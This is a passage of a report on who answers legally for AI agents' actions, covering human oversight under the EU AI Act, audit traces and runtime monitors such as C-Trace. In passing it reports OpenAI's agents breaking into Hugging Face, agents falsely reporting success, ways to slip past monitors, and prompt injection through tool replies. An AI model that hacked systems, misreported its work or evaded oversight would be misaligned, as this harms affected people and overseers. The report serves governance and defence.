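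Like other regulators' guidance, these statements create no new duties, so the practical risk comes from the underlying laws. The CMA's *Consumer protection enforcement guidance* states that the CMA will always consider its guidance but may depart from it on the facts of a case.

| Statement | Law behind it | Possible consequences of breaking that law |
|---|---|---|
| ICO announcement, 8 October | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | A fine of up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
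| Joint statement, 30 October | The laws each regulator enforces | Depends on the law |
| CMA guidance, March, revised in October | Consumer law, including the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, and compensation for consumers |
| FCA expectations, 24 November | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 and the FCA's rules | Fines or loss of authorisation; regulated business without authorisation is a crime |

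New Zealand's Commerce Commission told businesses on 18 November that they are responsible under existing law for the AI tools they use, including tools they buy from other companies, according to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026).

### Whose act it is

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal. The agent's acts bind the principal if they fall within the authority that the principal gave or appeared to give. An AI agent has no legal personality. Whether it can be an agent in the legal sense is a key question, according to *Spotlight on agentic AI* by the law firm Bristows. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, says that computer programs cannot be agents because they are instruments of the people who use them.

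On that view, the software's acts are the company's own, much as a letter is the company's own if a machine prints and posts it.

Contract law reaches a similar result in most cases. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person was aware of the terms. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that a currency exchange had no right to reverse trades that programs had made at about 250 times the market price. A party that makes a mistake can sometimes escape a contract if the other side knew about the mistake. Because a program cannot know this, the majority examined what the programmer knew or believed, and found no knowledge of a mistake.

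A retailer whose purchasing agent orders ten times too much stock might therefore have to pay for it, unless the seller realised the order was a mistake. However, the programs in *Quoine* were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same result. People who build a purchasing agent on a language model may have no belief about what it will order in a given case, so the test may give little help.

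Consumers' own agents raise a harder problem. In *AI shopping agents*, the law firm CMS asks how UK consumer law will apply to agents that can find and buy products for their users. Suppose a customer tells her agent to spend at most £200 and it spends £500. The shop, which has no way of knowing about the limit, could reasonably expect her to keep to the deal. She would try to hold the agent's supplier responsible or argue that her bank made a payment she had not authorised.

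The applicant with the mistaken job offer has a somewhat different argument, because two companies are involved. The scheduling firm is a legal person, so it can be the retailer's agent in the ordinary legal sense. The retailer would argue that it authorised the firm only to arrange interviews. The applicant would have a good reply if the retailer had told applicants that the scheduling system's messages were sent on its behalf, without mentioning any limit.

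### Autonomy as a defence

The best-known attempt to blame the software came in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died, and it wrongly told him he could claim the discount after travelling. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

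*Moffatt* binds no other court, and the chatbot in that case only gave information. But a regional court in Kiel, Germany, reached a similar result the same month. It ruled against a business information service whose software had wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the register for lack of assets. The service was liable even though no person had taken part, because it had deliberately chosen to use the software.

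A system's supplier can also face legal claims. In the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant alleged that Workday's screening software had discriminated against him when he applied to more than 100 employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that the company itself was the employers' legal agent, because they had allegedly delegated their traditional job of screening candidates to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants too. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

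California has since banned the autonomy defence by statute. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously. Defendants may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

That exception could be large. Under the statute, a defendant, such as a developer, can no longer use the claim that the agent acted alone as a defense in itself, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. In a case about an unexpected action, those two arguments would use much of the same evidence. The claimant must also still prove the other elements of a claim, such as negligence.

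Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, argues that liability under US consumer protection law extends to what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not be so broad. One likely reason is that the main federal hacking statute covers intentional access without authorisation, and a company whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a server may not have intended that access.

### Should the deployer answer first?

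The argument for holding deployers responsible starts from their choices. The retailer decided to let software rank applicants, accepted its permissions, and benefits because its recruiter no longer reads 400 applications. It is also the only company most applicants have dealt with. If the retailer could refer a complaint to the vendor, and the vendor could refer it to the model developer, an applicant would have to pursue a company she had never heard of over a model she cannot inspect. The law firm Ashurst describes this as the "many hands" problem, which gets worse when agents interact and one error leads to another. Employers are liable for their employees' wrongs on similar grounds, often even if they chose and supervised those employees carefully.

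One objection is that a deployer cannot see or control the model. An employer can question and retrain an employee, but the retailer can do neither with a model on someone else's servers, and it may not know that the vendor has replaced the model. If 500 employers use a model that undervalues foreign degrees, the developer could correct the fault once, but each employer would have to discover it separately, probably after rejecting applicants.

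This objection is weaker than it seems as a defence against the person harmed. The retailer could test the model without seeing inside it, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the country of the degree and comparing the rankings. If the vendor will not allow even that, the retailer can buy something else, whereas the applicant can neither test the model nor choose a different one.

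The objection is much stronger when it comes to who finally bears the cost. Some faults would escape any test that a chain of shops could reasonably run. A large bank can negotiate for its supplier to cover such losses, and the AI Act's rules on supplier agreements will help providers of high-risk systems get information from their suppliers. But a small retailer on standard terms may find the vendor's liability capped at a few months' fees. The Society for Computers and Law also notes in *When AI Acts* that passing risk to a supplier by contract does not remove the deployer's own liability to regulators.

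The deployer therefore seems the right party to answer first to the person harmed, provided it can recover the cost of faults it could not have found. UK regulators have been clear about the deployer's duties but have said much less about how it can recover those costs.

### The liability gap for model developers

Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps in legal liability remain, especially for AI model developers. A gap could arise because the developer usually has no contract with the person harmed, and negligence can be hard to prove. That person must show that the developer should have foreseen the harm and that its carelessness was a cause, even though the vendor wrote the instructions and the deployer chose the task. The EU AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models but gives injured people no right to claim damages from them.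 The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, closes part of the gap. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not negligence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so an injured person could also have a claim against the developer of a model that made an agent defective. The developer could reply that the defect lay in how the vendor designed the agent around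 the model.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. It also does not compensate people for discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses on their own, which are the harms an office agent is most likely to cause. Someone injured by a faulty medical agent could claim under the directive, but someone whose agent paid the wrong supplier probably could not.

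US law is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother blamed a chatbot company and Google for her son's suicide. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims proceed, including one against Google as a component maker. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court reached a final judgment on whether a model can be a defective component. The Federal Trade Commission has moved away from holding developers responsible for how others use their tools. Zweifel-Keegan recalls that Andrew Ferguson, now its chair, dissented in 2024 when the agency penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson objected to punishing a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. The agency set the Rytr order aside in December 2025.

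California's suit against OpenAI may test how far a developer's responsibility extends. The state sued over the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). It alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

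Even a win for California would leave much of the gap open. OpenAI was running its own agents in its own evaluation, so it was both developer and deployer. Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer sells access to a model, a vendor builds an agent on it, and a third company uses the agent.

### The rejected applicant

A woman who has managed shops for ten years applies for the manager's job in the hiring example. She took three years off to bring up her children, and the model marks down career gaps, so it ranks her 212th out of 400 and she is rejected.

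If she applied to a shop in Leeds, the retailer had to comply with British equality and data protection law. The vendor's duties under UK law are narrower and depend partly on whether it handles her data only on the retailer's instructions. If she applied in Lyon, French and EU law impose similar duties on the retailer. The model developer already has duties under the EU AI Act, and from December 2027 the Act's duties for high-risk systems may also apply to the vendor and the retailer.

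Responsibility is fairly easy to assign in her case. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer in Great Britain must not discriminate in the arrangements it makes for deciding whom to offer a job. The ranking is part of those arrangements, whoever wrote the software. Marking down career gaps is indirect discrimination if it puts women at a particular disadvantage and the retailer cannot justify it. She does not have to prove intent, so it would not help the retailer to show that the agent came up with the criterion itself.

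An employment tribunal could order the retailer to compensate her for lost earnings and injury to her feelings. However, she lost only a chance of the job. If a fair ranking would have put her on the shortlist of eight with the same prospects as everyone else, her chance was one in eight. If the job would have earned her £10,000 more, she would then receive £1,250 for lost earnings. The retailer might recover that from the vendor if their contract allows it. She could try to sue the vendor directly with an argument like the one in *Mobley*, but the Product Liability Directive would not help her even in Lyon, because it does not cover discrimination.

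The result changes if the cause was a wrong date of birth. Suppose she was among the 20 applicants whose details went to the background-check company, and its report described someone else's criminal record. She might have a data protection claim against the retailer, the background-check company or both. If both were responsible for the same damage, she could recover full compensation from either, and the two companies would have to divide the cost between themselves.

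She may also have no claim. If the model underrated her experience without using inaccurate data or putting any protected group at a disadvantage, the retailer has made the kind of poor choice that employers are generally free to make. Her rejection email would look the same in all three cases, so she would need records of the ranking to find out which applied.

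## Human oversight and records for a sequence of actions

Human oversight and record-keeping both depend on whether people can see the steps between the request and the shortlist. Records of how the system ranked the rejected shop manager exist only if the vendor or the retailer kept them. The recruiter might have noticed the mistake in time if the system had shown her more than eight names.

### What the EU AI Act will require

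From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require human oversight and automatic logging for high-risk systems such as the hiring agent. The July 2026 amendments, published in full on EUR-Lex, did not change the 2024 wording of the articles that contain these duties, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 (updated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They do add Article 26, on deployers, to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines.

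Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, here the vendor. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, in a way that suits the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The vendor can build the oversight measures into the software or specify measures for the retailer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

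- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- step in, or stop the system in a safe state.

Under Article 26, the retailer must choose overseers with the competence, training and authority for the job, and support them. It must monitor the agent according to the vendor's instructions. If the retailer has reason to think the agent may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the agent and inform the vendor and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

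These powers suit a system that produces a single score better than they suit an agent halfway through a task. Suppose the recruiter presses the stop button after the scheduling agent has invited three of the eight applicants. Reaching a safe state might mean sending the other five invitations or withdrawing the first three, and someone has to decide in advance which. The button may also have no effect, because the agent runs on another company's systems.

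Article 14 requires human approval before action in only one case. If a remote biometric identification system reports a match, two competent people must separately confirm it before the deployer acts on it, though police, border and asylum authorities may be exempt.

The logging rules are similarly general. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and supervise its operation. The article lists minimum contents for biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the results, but it has no such list for recruitment. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless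 other law provides otherwise. An authority can see the provider's logs if it makes a reasoned request.

Technical standards may eventually fill in the details. Nannini and colleagues describe a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, but it was still a confidential working draft in early 2026.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The hiring agent's ranking looks similar, since it determined which names the recruiter saw. She approved eight applicants, but arguably no person took part in rejecting the other 392.

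### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Method | What a person does | What it can prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | Accepts or rejects each action before it runs | Any harm that the reviewer recognises | It takes a lot of time, and reviewers tire |
| Approval at checkpoints | Decides on certain kinds of action only | Harm from those actions | Harm can build up through steps that need no approval |
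| Live monitoring | Watches, or responds to alerts | Further harm once she has noticed a problem | The first harmful action may take only seconds |
| Later audit | Examines traces of finished tasks | The same failure in future tasks | It comes too late for the people already affected |

If a task takes 1,000 actions and a person spends 20 seconds approving each one, reviewing the task takes more than five and a half hours. Although approving every step gives a person the most control in theory, Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a human reviewer would satisfy the letter of Article 14 but defeat its purpose.

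A deployer cannot always choose among the four options. The retailer can ask its vendor to add checkpoints, but the scheduling firm may offer it only a log. Kaptein and colleagues point out that checking afterwards is the only option when an outside service provides logs but no way to intercept an action. That is a reason to negotiate for more control before signing the contract, or to give the outside agent less to do.

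Combining different forms of oversight makes sense for most office tasks. Besides approving transfers of applicants' details, the retailer could set an alert for unusual behaviour and audit a sample of rankings every month.

### Where to put the checkpoints

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible and atypical actions. High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare and doing something that may create legal liability. Irreversible actions include deleting something permanently, making a payment and sending a message. Atypical actions depart from the agent's usual work, such as opening a database outside its task or choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own limits, such as requiring their approval for any purchase above a certain amount.

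Sending applicants' details to the background-check company meets two of these criteria, because the transfer is irreversible and involves sensitive data.

IMDA describes how X0PA, a recruitment software company, has recruiters approve both the shortlist and the final selection. The company's system shows them matching scores and the reasons for each ranking, and its training warns them that agents can misread unusual careers. That warning would help the shop manager with a career gap only if a recruiter opened her application. A retailer that has recruiters check the shortlist therefore also needs to show them some of the applicants the agent rejected.

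Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval according to what an action can change. It reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language and asks again if a previously approved command looks suspicious. Permanent approval means far fewer requests for the user to answer, but it also covers commands that run months later, when the user isn't watching.

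Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, reduced approval requests in another way, by letting developers run coding agents in a sandbox where the agents can execute some commands without asking. This seems the better approach where possible, because a sandbox limits the damage from a mistake even if no one notices it.

IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and state the risk, because a reviewer who receives pages of raw logs is unlikely to find the problem. If the agent proposes a plan, the reviewer may find it more useful to edit the plan than to accept or reject it. For high-risk actions, the company can require a written reason. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action by default.

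### How well people review agents

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work.

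Neither set of figures measures whether the users made good decisions. A 93% approval rate could mean that people had stopped reading the requests, or that 93% of the requests were fine. The figures also come from developers using one company's product, who can usually undo a bad file edit more easily than a recruiter can undo a rejection.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants found the agent's ordinary traces cumbersome to check. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident in their decisions, but it did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy. Measuring only reviewers' speed and confidence would therefore have made the redesign look like a success.

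IMDA recommends measuring human oversight as well as the agent. It suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. A low override rate may mean that reviewers are approving actions without checking them, and very short response times may indicate fatigue or too much trust in the agent. Companies can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Reviewers need training in how agents fail and enough expertise to judge the work, such as programming skills if they review an agent's code.

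Measures such as the override rate can warn of poor review, but they are weak evidence of good review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects only those 20, which gives an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who rejects 20 requests at random has the same rate but catches, on average, fewer than one of the wrong requests.

To tell the two apart, the company has to know which requests were wrong, and one way to know is to plant some wrong ones. Airport security services project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real luggage and record whether the screener reacts. The retailer could similarly add an obviously unfair ranking to the recruiter's queue every few weeks, as long as it removed the test before it affected anyone.

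### What a trace must contain

An auditor who arrives after the task has finished cannot ask the agent what it did and rely on the answer. To reconstruct the task, she needs a trace that contains:

- the request, who made it and when;
- the version of each component, including the model, instructions and tools, and of the rules in force;
- every output and action in order, with the data that went in and the reply that came back;
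- every action that the runtime refused or altered, and the rule it applied;
- every approval, with the reviewer's name, what the screen showed her and how long the approval lasted;
- every hand-off to another agent, with a reference to that agent's own trace;
- the work product as delivered, and any later changes.

Some of these records are easy to overlook. The outside system's reply matters because an agent may report success when a tool call failed. Refused actions matter because an agent that tried five times to open salary files has a problem, even if the runtime stopped it each time. Without a copy of what the screen showed, nobody can tell whether the recruiter missed a warning or never received one.

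For the rejected applicant, the trace also has to cover all 400 scores, because the shortlist contains nothing about her. Even a complete trace might not show that her career gap caused her low ranking. An investigator could test that by resubmitting her application without the gap, but would need the same version of the model.

Running the whole task again is a poor substitute for a record, because the agent may take different steps the second time. For checks that follow fixed rules, however, Kaptein and colleagues propose storing the inputs, the version of each rule, the score and the decision at every step, so that an auditor can repeat the calculation and get the same result.

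The auditor also has to know that nobody edited the trace. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, describe a common technique that gives each record a digital fingerprint, or hash. The software computes each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint:

h_i = SHA256(h_{i−1} ‖ R_i)

R_i is record number i, h_i is its fingerprint, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Changing record 12 would change every fingerprint from the twelfth onwards. But someone who controls the whole store could alter record 12 and then recompute the fingerprints from there on. To detect that, the company has to keep a recent fingerprint outside the store, for example with its auditor.

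### Privacy, volume and time limits

A detailed trace of the hiring task would help protect applicants, but it would contain copies of 400 job applications, 20 background checks and messages to eight people, so it would be a serious privacy risk if it leaked. Kaptein and colleagues suggest splitting the trace in two. One part would hold basic facts, such as which rule applied and who approved the action, and auditors could consult it routinely. The other would hold the personal content, and only people investigating an incident could open it.

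The split also helps with deletion. IMDA advises companies to prevent anyone from deleting records of agents' failures, while the GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions such as legal claims. If the permanent part contains only reference numbers and fingerprints, the company can delete an applicant's documents without breaking the chain. Short items still need care, because anyone can compute the fingerprint of a known email address and look for a match unless the company mixed in a secret value before fingerprinting it.

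It is better still to withhold sensitive data that the agent does not need. In an example from IMDA, the data privacy company Terminal 3 keeps salaries and bank details in a secure environment that its payroll agent cannot read. The agent works with reference codes, so its trace contains those codes instead of the data.

The trace need not take much storage if the company records only what each step adds. A language model usually receives the whole conversation again at each step. If each of 1,000 steps adds two kilobytes, storing every input in full takes 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 1,001,000 kilobytes, or about one gigabyte. Storing only the additions takes two megabytes, and the company can still rebuild every input from them, provided that the trace also records anything the runtime removed.

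Reviewing logs is harder than storing them. IMDA recommends focusing on high-risk activities, such as payments and database changes, and setting automatic alerts for attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls. Companies can also use statistical methods or other agents to find unusual traces. These methods tend to miss faults that affect every task equally. For example, if a model always marks down applicants with career gaps, none of its traces will look unusual.

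The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for the people affected. In France, someone who suffers discrimination at work or in recruitment has five years from discovering it to claim compensation. If a retailer deleted its logs after six months, the retailer and the applicant might both be unable to show how its agent ranked her. Keeping every application for five years would be hard to justify under the GDPR, but keeping the scores, versions and reasons in a restricted store would be easier.

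### Rules that depend on earlier steps

To catch the combination of a database read and an outside email before the email goes out, Kaptein and colleagues define a policy as a function of four inputs:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

- *A* is the agent's identity, including its registered purpose, owner and risk class.
- *P* is the path so far, meaning the completed steps with their inputs and outputs.
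- *s\** is the action that the agent proposes to take next.
- *Σ* is shared information about the company's other agents, such as which of them have opened restricted files.

The number is the probability that the proposed action would break the policy. For the rule "no external email after reading customer data", π is 1 if the proposed action *s\** is an external email and *P* includes a step that read customer data. Otherwise it is 0.

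A rule that checks only one message cannot enforce a policy that depends on where the agent got its information. Suppose a policy lets an agent email public prices to a supplier but not customers' account balances. In one run, the agent reads a public price list and emails the supplier "The figure is 4,200." In another, it reads a customer's balance, which happens to be the same number, and sends the supplier the same words. The rule must treat both emails the same way, so it gets one of them wrong. Blocking all external email would protect the balance, but it would also stop the agent from sending the price.

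The software can set a marker when the agent opens customer data and check the marker before each email, so it does not have to reread the whole path each time. This takes little computation, but the rule is crude because once the marker is set, the agent cannot even email a supplier about opening hours. Kaptein and colleagues also give a graduated version, which divides the sensitivity of the most sensitive data read so far by the top of the scale. An agent that had read data at level 3 out of 5 would score 0.6 whenever it tried to send anything outside.

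Several policies may apply to one action, so the framework combines their scores:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Three policies with scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 give a combined score of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.496. Depending on the combined score, the software allows the action, blocks it, or pauses to correct the agent or ask a person for approval. It asks for approval when the sequence of actions so far gives a reason to.

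The formula gives the true probability of at least one violation only if the policies' risks are independent. If two policies react to the same fact, the formula counts it twice. Adding policies can also block harmless actions, because many low scores combine into a high one. Ten scores of 0.1, for example, combine to about 0.65. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this second problem and recommend first running new policies without enforcement to see what they would have stopped.

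They also propose that a company should get as much useful work from its agents as it can while keeping the expected number of violations below a fixed limit. This is a reasonable way to manage minor breaches of internal rules, but it does not work as a legal standard, because a company that unlawfully discloses a customer's medical records cannot defend itself by showing that it stayed within the limit.

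The framework also has practical gaps. Its example system comes from Kyvvu, a company where Kaptein and Khan work, and its scores are severity ratings that nobody has yet calibrated against actual violations. If an agent writes a script and runs it as a single step, the trace may not show that the script both read the database and sent the email. An agent that can run its own code might also bypass the checks.

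Mohsenzadegan and colleagues use simpler outcomes: allow, review or deny. A single "deny" overrides any number of permissions, and an action that matches no rule goes to a person. Their system can also require evidence, such as a current approval before an agent changes live software. In tests on 60,000 synthetic cases, 98.9% of its decisions were correct, and it never allowed an action that it should have stopped.

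The system did less well on 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules. Two people who judged these cases independently agreed on every one, and the system was more cautious than they were. A language model came closer to their answers. Fixed rules may therefore be easier to audit and less likely to permit something harmful, but they may also send people more requests that they would have approved anyway. That could be a serious drawback, given how people handle large numbers of requests.

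### Testing data protection rules on running agents

Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026), in *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, tested whether such checks can enforce parts of the GDPR. Their system, C-Trace, sits between the agent and its tools. It labels each event with the kinds of personal data involved and the purpose, then applies four rules:

- If a purpose requires consent, the person must have consented before the agent uses her data for it.
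- The agent may use data only for purposes that the company has declared.
- A tool call may include only the data its purpose needs.
- After a person has asked for erasure, the agent may not disclose her data again.

Each rule except the second and third depends on what happened earlier in the conversation. In one test, a customer claims to have agreed to marketing "yesterday". C-Trace still blocks the marketing email, because only the company's own consent system can record consent.

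The researchers tried this on four agents, for shopping, air travel, medical records and opening bank accounts. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and did what users asked. Each agent went through 400 hostile conversations, 100 for each rule. The comparison included Presidio, a Microsoft tool that recognises personal data in single messages but keeps no history.

| Rule | Conversations with a violation, no monitor | Conversations with a violation, Presidio | Violations C-Trace missed when it overlooked 10% of data labels |
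|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | 50–100% | 46–100% | 5–10% |
| Declared purposes | 49–73% | 45–69% | 0% |
| Necessary data only | 42–90% | 0–46% | 2–3% |
| Erasure | 32–50% | 25–50% | 0–12% |

The ranges cover the four agents. Presidio caught much of the unnecessary data, which it could detect from a single message, but it did little about consent or erasure. This supports the argument that checking some rules requires a record of earlier actions.

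With perfect labels, C-Trace let no violation through and blocked none of the 400 harmless conversations. That result mostly confirms that the software applies its rules correctly. In real use, software has to work out from ordinary language what data a message contains, so the tests with faulty labels are more informative. When C-Trace overlooked half the labels, it missed up to 60% of violations. When it added wrong labels 10% of the time, it stopped up to 16% of harmless conversations.

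To check whether the rules match the law, Kahani and colleagues gave a language model the text of the GDPR and asked it to judge 251 of the violations. It agreed in 88% of cases overall but only 71% on consent, where the law leaves more room for interpretation. The same model also ran the agents, so the check was hardly independent. C-Trace also relies on the company to state its purposes and which of them need consent. If a retailer wrongly declares that its marketing needs no consent, C-Trace will pass every unlawful marketing email.

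The study is still good evidence that software can check such rules as the agent works. The checks took about two millionths of a second per event, far less than a call to a language model. The study does not measure how often current agents break the GDPR, because it tested an older model that never refused, with users who were trying to cause violations.

### What outsiders can check

The shop manager cannot inspect the retailer's traces, but the GDPR lets her request the personal data that the retailer holds about her. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that a person subject to an automated decision can also demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A court could order the retailer to disclose more. These options help only if she suspects something and the records still exist.

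Customers choosing an agent have even less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents. For 25 of them, the developer published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. Of the 13 agents with the most autonomy, only four had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself. Developers may well have run tests that they did not publish, but a retailer cannot use those results to compare two hiring agents.

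*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the companies signed with President Trump on 29 September.

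The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the control standards are ready. How much outsiders learn will depend on whether the auditors publish their findings and whether they examine traces of real tasks as well as written procedures. The accord covers companies that develop models and chips, so an auditor at OpenAI would have no reason to examine how a shop in Leeds ranked 400 applicants.

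## Duties when an agent uses outside tools

The call from the retailer's hiring agent to the background-check service may last only a few seconds. In that time, the agent sends 20 people's details to another company, which searches its records and returns reports that the agent uses to write the shortlist. The retailer has legal duties at several points in the call, and it can meet most of them only through controls set up beforehand.

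### One tool call, step by step

| Point in the call | In the hiring example | Duty that can arise |
|---|---|---|
| The model's request | The model outputs the tool's name and the details to send | Data minimisation: the request may include only what the check needs |
| The permission check | The runtime compares the request with the agent's permissions | Access control: the agent may use only the tools and records its task requires |
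| The data sent | The details travel to the background-check company | A lawful basis for the disclosure, security on the way and, if the company is abroad, lawful grounds for the transfer |
| The effect outside | The company searches its records, stores the enquiry and charges for it | Respect for the terms on which the owner allows access |
| The result returned | The reports reach the model | Accuracy, security against hostile content, and record-keeping |

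Most of these duties come from the EU or UK GDPR and already apply to the retailer. From December 2027, the AI Act will add accuracy, cybersecurity and logging requirements for high-risk systems.

A conventional program sends the same fields every time, so a lawyer can approve the connection once. An agent's model chooses the tool and writes the request itself. As Kahani and colleagues point out, the same agent can therefore comply with the GDPR in one conversation and break it in the next, with no change to its code, instructions or model. Their monitor, C-Trace, treats a call with one purpose as meeting the data-minimisation rule if

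C ⊆ N(p)

where C is the set of data categories in the request and N(p) is the set that purpose p needs. Suppose a background check needs a name, a date of birth and an address. If the model adds the applicant's work history, C contains something that N(p) does not. The monitor can then block the call, or remove the work history and check the request again.

If a call serves two purposes, C-Trace accepts any data that either of them needs, so a company could loosen the limit by giving its calls more purposes.

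The permission check also has to cover where the data goes. If the applicant applied in Lyon and the service is outside the EU, the GDPR allows the transfer only on certain grounds, such as a European Commission decision that the country protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses. If the usual service is down and the agent tries a backup in another country, the transfer could be unlawful even though the request contains the same three fields.

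A tool's reply may be wrong or contain an attacker's instructions. IMDA recommends taint tracing, which maps how untrusted data can move through the system. It also recommends strict formats for what an agent sends to a tool, and such formats work for replies too. If the background-check service can answer only "clear", "record found" or "no match", an attacker has little room to hide an instruction, though the answer may still be about the wrong person.

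### Least privilege

Least privilege means that an agent gets only the access its task needs. In IMDA's example, a coding assistant that already has the latest software documentation may not need to search the web. IMDA adds that an agent's permissions should expire, should not be transferable by the agent, and should not exceed those of the person it works for. For example, an agent acting for a recruiter who cannot open salary records should not be able to open them either.

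An agent's permissions can be exact. At Terminal 3, a data privacy company, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each monthly run of the payroll agent, listing the employee records the agent may use and the maximum it may pay out. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that it doesn't allow.

IMDA's advice is voluntary, but the GDPR requires much of what it recommends. Companies must secure personal data and, by default, limit how much of it they process and how accessible it is. Nannini and colleagues argue that the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems implies limits on an agent's privileges that are enforced outside the model. The European standard meant to supply the details was still a working draft in early 2026.

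Where the limit is set matters because an instruction such as "do not open salary files" is only more text for the model to process. The model may misread it or follow a later instruction that contradicts it. If the runtime has no permission to open the files, the agent can't open them, whatever the model outputs. IMDA therefore prefers controls that prevent a call over instructions that discourage it.

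A company still has to test whether the limits work. City Developments, a Singapore property group, had the consultancy Knovel test an internal agent with seven user accounts across four areas of the business. The testers used restricted accounts to ask indirectly about forbidden subjects, for instance asking about a hotel's quarterly revenue from an account limited to property data. They compared the answers with those that authorised users received. Such tests can reveal leaks that a list of permissions would not, such as when an agent refuses to open a report but repeats a figure from it.

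### Test agents that reached real systems

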